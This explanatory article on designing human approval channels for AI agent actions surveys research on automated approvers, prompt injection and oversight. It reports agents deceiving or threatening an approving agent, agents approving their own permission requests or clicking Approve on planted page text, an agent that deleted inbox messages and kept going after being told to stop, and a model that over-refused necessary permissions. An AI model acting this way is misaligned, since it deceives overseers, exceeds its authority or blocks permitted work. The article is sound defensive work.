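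The models did worst on the display when an attacker had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, catching 88% of these changes. The invoice would probably be harder because an instruction to pay this week's bills contains no account numbers to check it against, whereas the user's task gave the models something to compare with the display.

On that display, the models refused 16% of harmless requests, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. Without the refusals that cited placeholder text, the overall rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder text was a flaw in the test material, but it hardly affects the main result. The models would still have caught 92% of harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

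Removing the agent's explanation from the trusted display changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models apparently relied on the real details when they had them. But each agent gave only one short explanation, and an agent that can keep arguing may have more influence.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, let agents argue. One AI agent sought approval from another, which checked its requests against a written policy or similar document. Each request contained grounds for rejection. The researchers told the first agent to win approval by a particular method and measured how much the approval rate rose, in percentage points:

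| Method | Rise in approvals |
|---|---|
| Deception | 31 |
| Persuasion | 19 |
| Threats | 6 |

Some of the increase came from extra chances, because an agent with these instructions could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the approver's first decision. The effect of deception is still large, which supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's messages away from its classifier. The effect of threats was small, which suggests that automated approvers are less susceptible to threats than to deception. Some agents threatened to harm a named person, but the approver never gave a threat as its reason for approving.

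Like people, automated approvers can read the exact command and still miss what it does. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and creates new ones. But the project's own settings determine what "clean" deletes, and that could include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing safeguards on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. The harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of tasks, depending on the safeguard. The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment that it can restore, shows an AI approver what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. Caper reduced the harm to 7.8% of tasks and blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. One of the six safeguards was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model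 as the classifier, so its score may not match the performance of Anthropic's product.

A trial run wouldn't work for the invoice, because the system can't take back a real transfer after inspecting the result. But a trial run is less necessary for a payment tool with a few clear fields, since the call already includes the payee, amount and account.

### Agents that answer their own permission requests

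An agent that operates a phone or a browser may meet permission requests and answer them itself.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports how four models responded when Android-style permission requests interrupted their tasks. In one case, an agent was setting an alarm when the Clock app requested microphone access so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Setting an alarm doesn't require microphone access, so the researchers expected the agent to refuse or ask the user.

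They then repeated the test with a one-sentence reminder to check whether the task required the permission. These are the shares of requests that the models granted:

| Model | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, with reminder | Necessary | Necessary, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69.2% | 22.7% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | 56.1% | 18.2% | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| Doubao | 26.8% | 15.7% | 74.2% | 68.2% |
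| GPT | 25.6% | 2.6% | 67.6% | 34.9% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, but it also made GPT refuse many requests it should have granted. Stricter instructions almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but the models then granted only 16% to 53% of the necessary requests. The GPT and Gemini models were GPT-5 and a version of Gemini 3 Flash, so newer models may do better.

The name on the request also affected whether the models approved it. During a calendar task, they granted a permission in 26 of 32 trials when the request appeared to come from the Calendar app, and in none of 32 when the same request came from a music app.

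If an agent like this operates the finance manager's phone, the phone is no longer a separate device for approvals. The agent could tap Approve on a push notification, although a passkey would still require her fingerprint or PIN.

Browser agents can make a similar mistake when an attacker plants text on a page. In all 73 runs without a defence in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a two-sentence note led agents to approve access or set up a connection to an outside address, though the user's task mentioned neither. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the service itself compared each request with the task, none of 70 attacks succeeded, even though the agent sent the unauthorized request every time.

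### Reports that a person has approved

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to give weight to instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude, and Claude's users. Claude should treat instructions inside emails, web pages and tool results as information rather than commands.

The same rule covers answers from subagents, which are agents that Claude has given part of a task. If a subagent reports that the manager has approved the £48,000 payment, Claude should treat the report as a claim to weigh, not as authorization for the payment.

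A Claude that assigns work to a subagent, however, counts as that subagent's operator or user, so "the manager has approved this, pay it" arrives as an instruction from a principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind such instructions. An agent without permission to pay might also be able to start another agent that has that permission.

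Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed it only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't check whether the user authorized the payment.

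Auto mode checks for this when one agent gives work to another, because the subagent will treat the task as the user's request. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

Another solution is to record the person's approval outside the agents' conversation. In Codex, a user can overrule the reviewer by choosing the refused action from a list. Codex records the approval for that exact action and one retry, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override it. Microsoft's design also prevents a model's output from completing a step that requires a person, as Kodathala and colleagues confirmed in their tests.

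For the invoice, a gateway that checks the manager's signature on the payment doesn't need to trust the agent's claim that she approved it.

### Whether a person still has to decide

Wang and colleagues argue that human judgment is indispensable with current models. An automated approver has to judge actions against the user's instructions, which are often vague, and even a perfect model has no access to preferences the user never expressed. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the approver. A person who writes a rule or approves an action expresses their intent directly, so no model has to infer it. As further support, Wang and colleagues cite their April survey of 21 products, none of which relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

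The argument from industry practice is now out of date, because auto mode does check whether the user authorized an action and became a default four months later. The other arguments have more support. When Anthropic's classifier failed, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to, and both OpenAI's testers and Smith and colleagues got automated approvers to approve things they should have refused.

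But approving an action doesn't always reliably show what the user wants. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, probably without deciding that they wanted it to run. Auto mode blocked most of the same commands. Wang and colleagues accept that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and favour combining automated filtering with human judgment on selected decisions.

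The invoice example shows why it makes sense to combine automated approval with a human check. An automated approver can stop a payment to a changed account as reliably on the five-hundredth payment as on the first. But a person still has to call the supplier, and the approver should keep refusing the payment until a record that the agent can't edit shows that someone has called.

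## Which channels for which actions

A call to the supplier is worth making before a £48,000 payment to a new account, but if the finance manager had to call about every £12 parking fee, she would be better off without the agent. A company can avoid this by sorting actions into risk classes, which are groups of actions that share an approval rule because they could do similar harm.

### Sorting actions by risk

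Five questions are enough to sort most actions:

- Can somebody undo it?
- How much could it cost if it is wrong?
- Whom does it affect?
- Is the recipient new?
- Does it give anyone new access?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a similar list and adds the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. The agent has good reason to ask the user when its confidence is low, but it shouldn't skip the question just because its confidence is high, since a hijacked agent can report whatever confidence lets it avoid asking.

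The amount of money at stake is also a poor guide, on its own, to which channel should authorize an action. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Little money was at stake, but the customer who lost a place had not asked an agent to do anything. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by recommending that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

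Granting new access may be more dangerous than making a payment, even if no money moves at first. If the agent adds a thief's account to a supplier's record, later payments meant for the supplier will go to the thief. Registering a thief's phone for approvals would be worse, because the thief could then approve payments to anyone.

One tool can carry out actions in very different classes. Consider two uploads of the same customer list:

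```
upload(file="customers.csv", to="company-backup")
upload(file="customers.csv", to="public-downloads")
```

An agent can use the same upload tool to make a routine backup or to leak data. A rule for the whole tool must either interrupt every backup or let the leak through. Yan built a program with this problem: it uses a language model to classify tools by their names, descriptions and accepted inputs, but doesn't read the details of each call. In a test with deliberately difficult tools, Yan simulated a user who had banned one kind of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools that could perform the banned action and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

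Reading the destination helps, but a folder named "company-backup" may be open to the public, so the software that assigns the class has to check with the storage service who can currently read it. This check can still miss a two-step leak, in which the agent uploads the customer list to a private folder and later shares the folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving one action at a time can't reveal this kind of harm, and that a request should show the combined consequence. The request to share the folder would then have to show that it contains the customer list.

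### Existing schemes

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published two schemes for agents. One, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person's approval. The middle tier is safe only for actions that someone can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who hears about an irreversible action afterwards has no control over it.

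The second scheme, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets agents read without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers, a separate channel or still only one reviewer. A company could therefore follow the advice and release £48,000 on one reviewer's click. The scheme also allows approval by email, and an agent with access to the mailbox could answer those requests itself. AWS gives stronger advice on classifying actions by risk. It recommends fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same material as the agent might be deceived in the same way.

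Cursor lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require extra proof of identity or deny it, according to Wang and colleagues.

NIST's login guidelines have three assurance levels. A password alone can satisfy the lowest, the middle one requires two factors, and the highest requires a phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its hardware. An agency picks a level based on the harm a wrong login could do. But the levels describe how strong the evidence of someone's identity is, and a manager who logs in at the highest level can still approve the wrong account.

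Under the European Commission's payment regulation, a bank may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on repeated use. It may also do so for transfers of any size between a customer's own accounts at that bank, since the money stays with its owner. Larger payments to other people can qualify if the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough and nothing about the payment looks unusual. A company could adapt the fraud-rate condition for its agents by relaxing the approval rule for a class of actions only while mistakes in that class stay rare.

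When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before the organization using the system acts on it. Separate verification matters because a second person who only countersigns adds little. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

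Government advice on agents is more general. In guidance released in May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies called for human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their examples as "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" (network egress means sending data out of the organization's network). In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". Neither passage specifies a channel, so a "yes" typed into the agent's own chat could arguably satisfy both.

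### When asking is worth the cost

A request is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

$$\text{ask} \iff p \times c \times L > K$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $c$ is the chance that the approver catches it, $L$ is the loss if nobody catches it, and $K$ is the loss caused by asking.

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, so $p$ is 0.001, and $c$ is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that people blocked in Anthropic's test. Asking is then worth £6.80 when the possible loss $L$ is £50,000, and 7p when it is £500. $p$ and $L$ are assumptions, and $c$ comes from paid testers judging computer commands, so it may be far off for a finance manager judging payments.

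If each request takes 30 seconds of someone's time at £40 an hour, $K$ is about 33p, and asking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about £2,450. Delay can add to the cost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that need information from people, with separate costs for sending a question, answering it and each period of waiting.

A supplier's change of bank details is much riskier than an ordinary payment. If one such change in 50 were fraudulent, asking about the £48,000 invoice would be worth about £130. The same reasoning can justify a more expensive check. Replacing a check that catches a share $c_1$ of harmful actions with one that catches $c_2$ is worthwhile if

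$$p \times (c_2 - c_1) \times L > \text{the extra cost}$$

A call to the supplier might take ten minutes, and if it would catch 90% of the frauds, it is worth about £730 more than a prompt alone.

The formula treats $c$ as fixed, but each extra request can lower it. Suppose the manager approves ten £50,000 payments in one sitting and catches 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. At the same $p$, those ten requests are worth £85. If the company adds 100 requests for £500 payments and her catch rate falls to 5%, as the testers' did later, the original ten are worth only £25 and the extra hundred add £2.50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument, treating a reviewer's attention as a budget. In its example, a reviewer can read five requests carefully but could easily miss a malicious action among hundreds.

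A company can estimate $c$ for its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers harmless requests that contain a real mistake, and blocking those requests before they run. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take to answer and how often they refuse. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than the company's policy gives it.

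### Running totals

A thief can avoid an approval threshold by splitting payments, as with the manager's £25,000 limit. If the agent needs approval only for payments above £2,450, a thief could take £48,000 in 20 payments of £2,400 without the agent ever asking.

Keeping a running total of earlier actions stops a payment from being split to avoid approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the default limit is five actions or $200 in ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data. Beyond that, the user has to give fresh approval, even if a standing grant would otherwise cover the action. In their tests, splitting a payment worked every time without a running total and never with one.

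A patient thief could still get around that limit. At $200 every ten minutes, an agent could send up to $28,800 in a day, so a company also needs daily and monthly limits.

Under European law, a bank may skip strong authentication for a payment of up to €30 if the earlier payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. These totals reset only after a full check, not after a set time. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) sets the British amounts at £25 and £85. Because each limit counts only earlier payments, the current payment can take the total past it. Read literally, the European rule lets a thief take up to €130 under the first limit, or €180 under the second, before the bank must run a full check.

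A thief can't reset the count by waiting, but it restarts each time the customer passes a full check for another payment. A finance manager who approves ten payments a day could give a hijacked agent ten new allowances. Counting by recipient and by calendar period as well would prevent that. The count also has to include every session and every agent, or two agents could each use the full allowance.

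Limits on totals work for other actions too. A company could cap how many customer records an agent reads in a day, or how many outsiders it emails.

### Asking always, never or selectively

Kodathala and colleagues simulated different rules for when to ask. Their simulated approver worked through ten tasks and became more likely to approve each time a prompt appeared. These were the results with their middle estimate of fatigue:

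| When the agent asks | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.62 |
| Only about amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

Asking for approval selectively did slightly better than asking about every action, but the two policies failed in different ways. Of the selective policy's 0.31, 0.25 came from actions it allowed without a prompt and only 0.06 from attacks that got past the approver.

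By a rough calculation, the approver let through a smaller share of attacks when fewer requests left them more attentive. Without approvals, 62 attacks in 100 succeeded. When every action needed approval, the tired approver let through 35 of those 62, or 56%. When only some actions needed approval, 25 of the 62 attacks bypassed the approver, who let through 6 of the other 37, or 16%.

That improvement depends on how quickly the researchers assumed the approver would tire. They report that the policies rank differently under other fatigue settings, and an approver who never tired would presumably do best when asked about everything. The simulation therefore doesn't establish which policy a company should choose. But most of the successful attacks under the selective policy went through without anyone being asked, which shows the weakness of a narrow rule. A rule that also covered deletions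 and messages to strangers should stop some of these attacks, though it would prompt the approver more often.

### Rules that users write

A company could instead let each user decide when the agent should ask. In Yan's August 2026 study, 35 people each set four rules before supervising an assistant through a simulated day. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

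People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. Their rate of blocking the assistant's excessive behavior was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually, with a margin of error of 12 points. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

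The case for choosing "never" was clearest for private information. None of the tasks required the assistant to read any, so "never" would have prevented every such intrusion without blocking anything the tasks needed. Only 10 of the 35 chose it, although they couldn't have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't require private information. Elsewhere, "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks did require.

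The gap was similar, at 25 points, among the people the software assigned at random, although only 16 of them had written rules. The study doesn't explain why people who had written rules approved more when asked. They may have felt the rules had already protected them.

The four categories were also broad. If the rule is "ask before paying anyone new" instead of "ask before spending money", the agent can pay familiar payees without asking and check with the user only about the risky cases. A company can offer the narrower rule as a default so that users don't have to write it themselves. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

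### Matching approvals to actions

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for each kind of consequential action, such as transfers, deletions and permission changes, even if the rules differ. The table below lists such rules, drawn from the evidence on channels. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The amounts are examples.

| Type of action | Example | Approval |
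|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, affects only the user | Edit a draft in a project folder | None, but the software keeps the old version |
| Easy to undo, affects colleagues | Move an internal meeting | None in advance, but the software notifies them and offers an undo button |
| Hard to undo, small loss | Pay a supplier £300 | One click on a trusted display, or a standing grant with a running total |
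| Hard to undo, larger loss, familiar recipient | Pay £10,000 to an account the company has used before | A passkey on a separate device, bound to the exact payment |
| Larger loss and a new recipient, or any new access | Pay £10,000 to a new account, or give a colleague access to payroll | The same passkey, after someone confirms the details by a route the agent doesn't control |
| New recipient or new access, with a loss above one person's limit | Pay £48,000 to a changed account | Two people on separate devices in different places, then a day's wait |

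If an action fits two rows, the stricter one applies. A £48,000 payment to a familiar account would still need a second approver if it is above the manager's own limit, but it wouldn't need the wait.

Small payments to new recipients need only a click, because otherwise the manager would have to phone every café the agent orders from. Adding a café to a list of trusted payees needs more than a click, because it creates new access. European law similarly distinguishes small payments from changes to the list.

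A company can sometimes move an action to a milder row by making it easier to undo. An agent that puts old records in a holding folder for 30 days needs much less supervision than one that deletes them at once. The same goes for an agent whose emails stay in the outbox for ten minutes before they are sent. Adding such a delay may take less work than improving the approval process, and it works even when nobody reads the approval request.

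For the channels themselves, the evidence supports these limits:

| Channel | What it may start on its own |
|---|---|
| Prompt in the agent's window | Small losses, if software the agent can't alter draws the prompt and receives the click. Otherwise, only work that is easy to undo |
| Workplace chat | Work that is easy to undo, from an account on an approver list |
| Email or text message | Work that is easy to undo, if the agent can't read the messages. Otherwise, nothing |
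| Incoming phone call | Nothing |
| Call-back to a known number | Nothing, but it can supply the check on a new recipient |
| Push notification | Small losses, if the notification shows the exact action |
| Passkey on a phone | Larger losses to familiar recipients, if a trusted page shows the action |
| Device with its own screen | The same as a passkey, for actions short enough to fit on the screen |
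| Automated approver | Work that is easy to undo, and small losses within fixed limits |

The table doesn't list approval by a second person because that approval also has to come through some channel. If the director approves the £48,000 by replying in Slack, a thief needs only the director's Slack account to fake the second approval.

People can still discuss requests in the weaker channels, so the buyer may see the £48,000 request in the finance channel and object during the one-day wait.

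### Stopping an action

An objection needs less proof than an approval. If a text that appears to come from the buyer says "stop, the supplier never changed banks", the company should hold the payment even if it can't be sure who sent it.

Suppose wrongly delaying the invoice costs £200 in late fees and wrongly paying it costs £48,000. Holding the payment is worthwhile if the chance that the objection is right is more than 1 in 241. Paying because of a message makes sense only if the chance that the message is right is more than 240 in 241. An ordinary text message may well be reliable enough to justify holding the payment, but it will rarely be reliable enough to justify making it.

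Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which calls for more caution about instructions that unlock new behavior than about instructions to be more careful. For example, if a user's message includes an instruction not to curse, supposedly from the company running the service, Claude can follow it without checking the source, because it would accept that request from the user anyway.

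The argument is weaker when someone sends false stop messages on purpose. An attacker could hold up a company's payroll every Friday, or a rival could delay an order until the supplier sells the goods to someone else. The damage is then greater than the late fee. A message from a weak channel should therefore pause an action for a few hours rather than cancel it. If somebody keeps sending pauses, a manager should be able to overrule them with a passkey.

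Lifting a pause lets the action proceed, so it needs the same approval that the action originally required. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for a genuine objection and then send a fake "all clear".

A weak channel should only be able to leave things as they are. Some requests to stop something remove a protection. For example, "stop the backups" and "stop asking me about new payees" both make later harm more likely, so the company should treat them as requests for new access.

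Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If it is moving customer records to a new database, a pause after it deletes the old copy but before it saves the new one would lose them. Askell and colleagues compare this to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. The software should treat steps like these as a group and pause only before or after the whole group.

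A stop also has to work when the agent ignores it. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A company should therefore send the stop to the gateway or runtime that carries out the agent's actions, rather than as a message the agent can overlook or dispute.

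### Lost devices, absent approvers and emergencies

Strict rules will sometimes block an action that the company needs. If the agent can then fall back on a weaker channel, an attacker will try to trigger that fallback, so it should be as strong as the channel it replaces.

When the manager loses her phone, she should be able to report it through any channel, because disabling the phone can only block actions, not authorize them. Registering a new phone lets whoever holds it approve any payment she can, so it belongs in the strictest row of the table. She could go to the office in person, where a colleague who knows her and a member of the security staff both confirm the new phone. The company should also notify her at every address it has for her, in case someone else requested the new phone.

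The simplest precaution is to register a spare passkey in advance and lock it in a safe. Recovery by emailed code would undo the protection if the agent can read the user's email. In a related case, European payment law requires banks to warn customers before repeated failed attempts permanently block their means of payment, and to provide a secure way to regain access.

An approver may be on holiday or asleep, so AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or to management. If nobody answers, the action usually stays blocked. The second reviewer needs a device registered in their own name, because if a manager lends out her phone and PIN, nobody can tell who approved what. The second reviewer also has to know enough to judge the request, because a thief who reads the manager's out-of-office message could time the fraud for a week when someone unfamiliar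 with the supplier is answering.

While the agent waits for an answer, it can keep looking for the information itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a waiting agent does this as long as the likely saving exceeds the cost of another search. In one example, it gives up after five failed searches. For the invoice, the agent could look for an older contract that lists the supplier's bank. What it finds may help the deputy, but it can't count as approval.

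In many emergencies, the urgent step is to stop something. If someone has broken into the payment system, an employee with only a desk phone should be able to freeze outgoing payments. Restarting a failed server and restoring lost data are harder cases, because a wrong restart can make things worse. The six agencies include system resets in their examples of actions that need human approval, but an engineer may need a reset at three in the morning.

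A company can list a few emergency actions in advance, such as restarting a named server or restoring last night's backup. One on-call engineer could approve any of them alone with a passkey. The system would alert colleagues immediately, and someone else would review the decision the next day.

Payments to new accounts should not be on that list, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent. If the supplier really will stop deliveries unless it gets the £48,000 tonight, the manager can offer to pay into the old account. A genuine supplier may still have access to it, and a thief almost certainly won't.
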